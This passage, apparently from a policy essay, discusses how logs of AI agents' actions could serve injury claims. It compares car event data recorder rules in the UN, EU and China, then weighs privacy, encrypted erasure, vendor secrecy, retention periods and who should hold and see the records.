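Rules for cars are more specific. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that take over lane keeping from the driver, requires a recorder for automated driving in addition to the ordinary event data recorder. This recorder stores the time the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency maneuver. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version in use at the time. Such a record could have shown whether Autopilot was on when Micah Lee's car left the highway, though it would not have shown what the car's sensors detected.

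The EU has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024. Its regulation covers all of a car's safety systems, while the US rule covers only some, such as seat belts and airbags. But the EU regulation forbids the recorder to store anything that could identify the car or its owner, and gives national authorities access to the data only for accident research and analysis. A claimant may therefore need other evidence to link a data file to a particular car, and will depend on national law to obtain the file.

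China has required event data recorders in new passenger cars since 2022. A newer standard, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026 and requires automated driving systems at Level 3 and above to record their own operation, the driver's actions and the car's surroundings. Of these rules, it comes closest to helping an expert explain why a car failed to brake, but a full replay would still need the raw sensor data and the software.

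A car's recorder can also use the sudden change in speed during a crash as a trigger to save the last few seconds. Nothing similar happens when an agent deletes the wrong file, and the owner may not notice for weeks. An agent's recorder therefore has to save everything as it happens.

### Reasons to record less

Privacy is the best of these reasons, because an agent's inputs may include medical letters, passwords and messages from people who never agreed to its use. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and giving only investigators the complete versions. Kirgis and colleagues also favor removing identifying details and controlling access.

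With encryption, an operator can honor a user's right to have data erased without breaking the chain of hashes. The operator encrypts each entry with a separate key and puts the hash of the encrypted version in the chain. To erase an entry, the operator destroys its key. Nobody can then read the entry, but the chain can still be verified. An operator that already expects a lawsuit must keep the key.

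Vendors also want to keep their hidden instructions and filters secret, and some customers have agreements that prohibit the vendor from storing any data. Ezell and colleagues accept that these agreements can prevent a full investigation and suggest limiting who can get them. Alternatively, the vendor could encrypt its part of the record and return it with each answer. The customer would store the data without being able to read it, and a court could later order the vendor to decrypt it. The vendor would have to keep only the keys and the model that produced the answers.

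The least defensible reason for not keeping full logs is that they help the other side. Suppose a vendor faces 100 disputes worth $100,000 each, and claimants could prove liability in 30 with full logs but only 10 without them. Keeping the logs would cost the vendor $2 million in the 20 additional cases it would lose, far more than the cost of storage. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability already discourages companies from documenting incidents.

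Current rules do little to change this calculation. Federal Rule 37(e) penalizes losing data but not choosing never to record it. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, called for developers to report the events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable", so a developer that kept few records would have had little to report. If courts instead presumed causation whenever a required field was missing, the vendor in the example could lose all 100 disputes, or $10 million, if it kept no logs, compared with $3 million if it kept them.

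That presumption would be fair only if the vendor knew beforehand which fields it had to keep. Business customers can specify them in a contract, but a pedestrian or a patient has no contract with the vendor. Legislators or regulators would have to specify the fields for agents that can injure strangers.

### How long to keep the record, and who should hold it

Existing rules and proposals give different answers, and most of them were not written with injury claims in mind.

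| Rule or proposal | How long | Who holds the data | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ezell and colleagues | A default period, longer for risky tasks or after an incident | Developers and the organizations using the agent | Investigators, on request |
| EU AI Act | At least six months | Whichever company controls the log | Regulators, on request |
| ISO draft, as VDE summarizes it | Long term only for legal or regulatory needs | Set by the organization's own rules | Outsiders with permission and adequate security |
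| EU car recorders | Until the recorder overwrites them | The car | National authorities, for research |

Six months is short compared with the time victims have to sue. California generally allows two years for an injury claim. The EU's product liability directive allows three years from when the victim knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. It normally bars claims brought more than ten years after the product went on the market. A company could therefore comply with the AI Act and delete its logs after six months, while a victim still had two and a half years to sue.

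Keeping every conversation for ten years would be disproportionate. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer periods for agents that give financial advice, use people's accounts to make purchases or handle information about weapons. An operator could apply the same idea to individual runs, keeping complete logs for six months, or for several years if the run deleted data, moved money or controlled a machine. The configuration records and hashes are small enough to keep for the full ten years. At 10 KB a run, 10,000 runs a day would produce about 365 GB in that time.

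No single company should hold the only copy of an agent's records. The operator knows what its employees asked for and approved, and the vendor knows which model answered. Each can keep its own part if both parts carry the same request number and an outside service holds their hashes. A custodian could hold encrypted copies of the records from the riskiest runs in case either company goes out of business.

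Access could depend on how serious the harm was. Ezell and colleagues suggest that severe incidents may justify letting investigators examine the model itself, on the developer's premises or through a special interface. For a smaller loss, the claimant might receive only the entries from the affected run, with Merkle proofs that they belong to the original log. The claimant would also need the numbers of the entries before and after them, because genuine entries can still mislead if the company has left one out.
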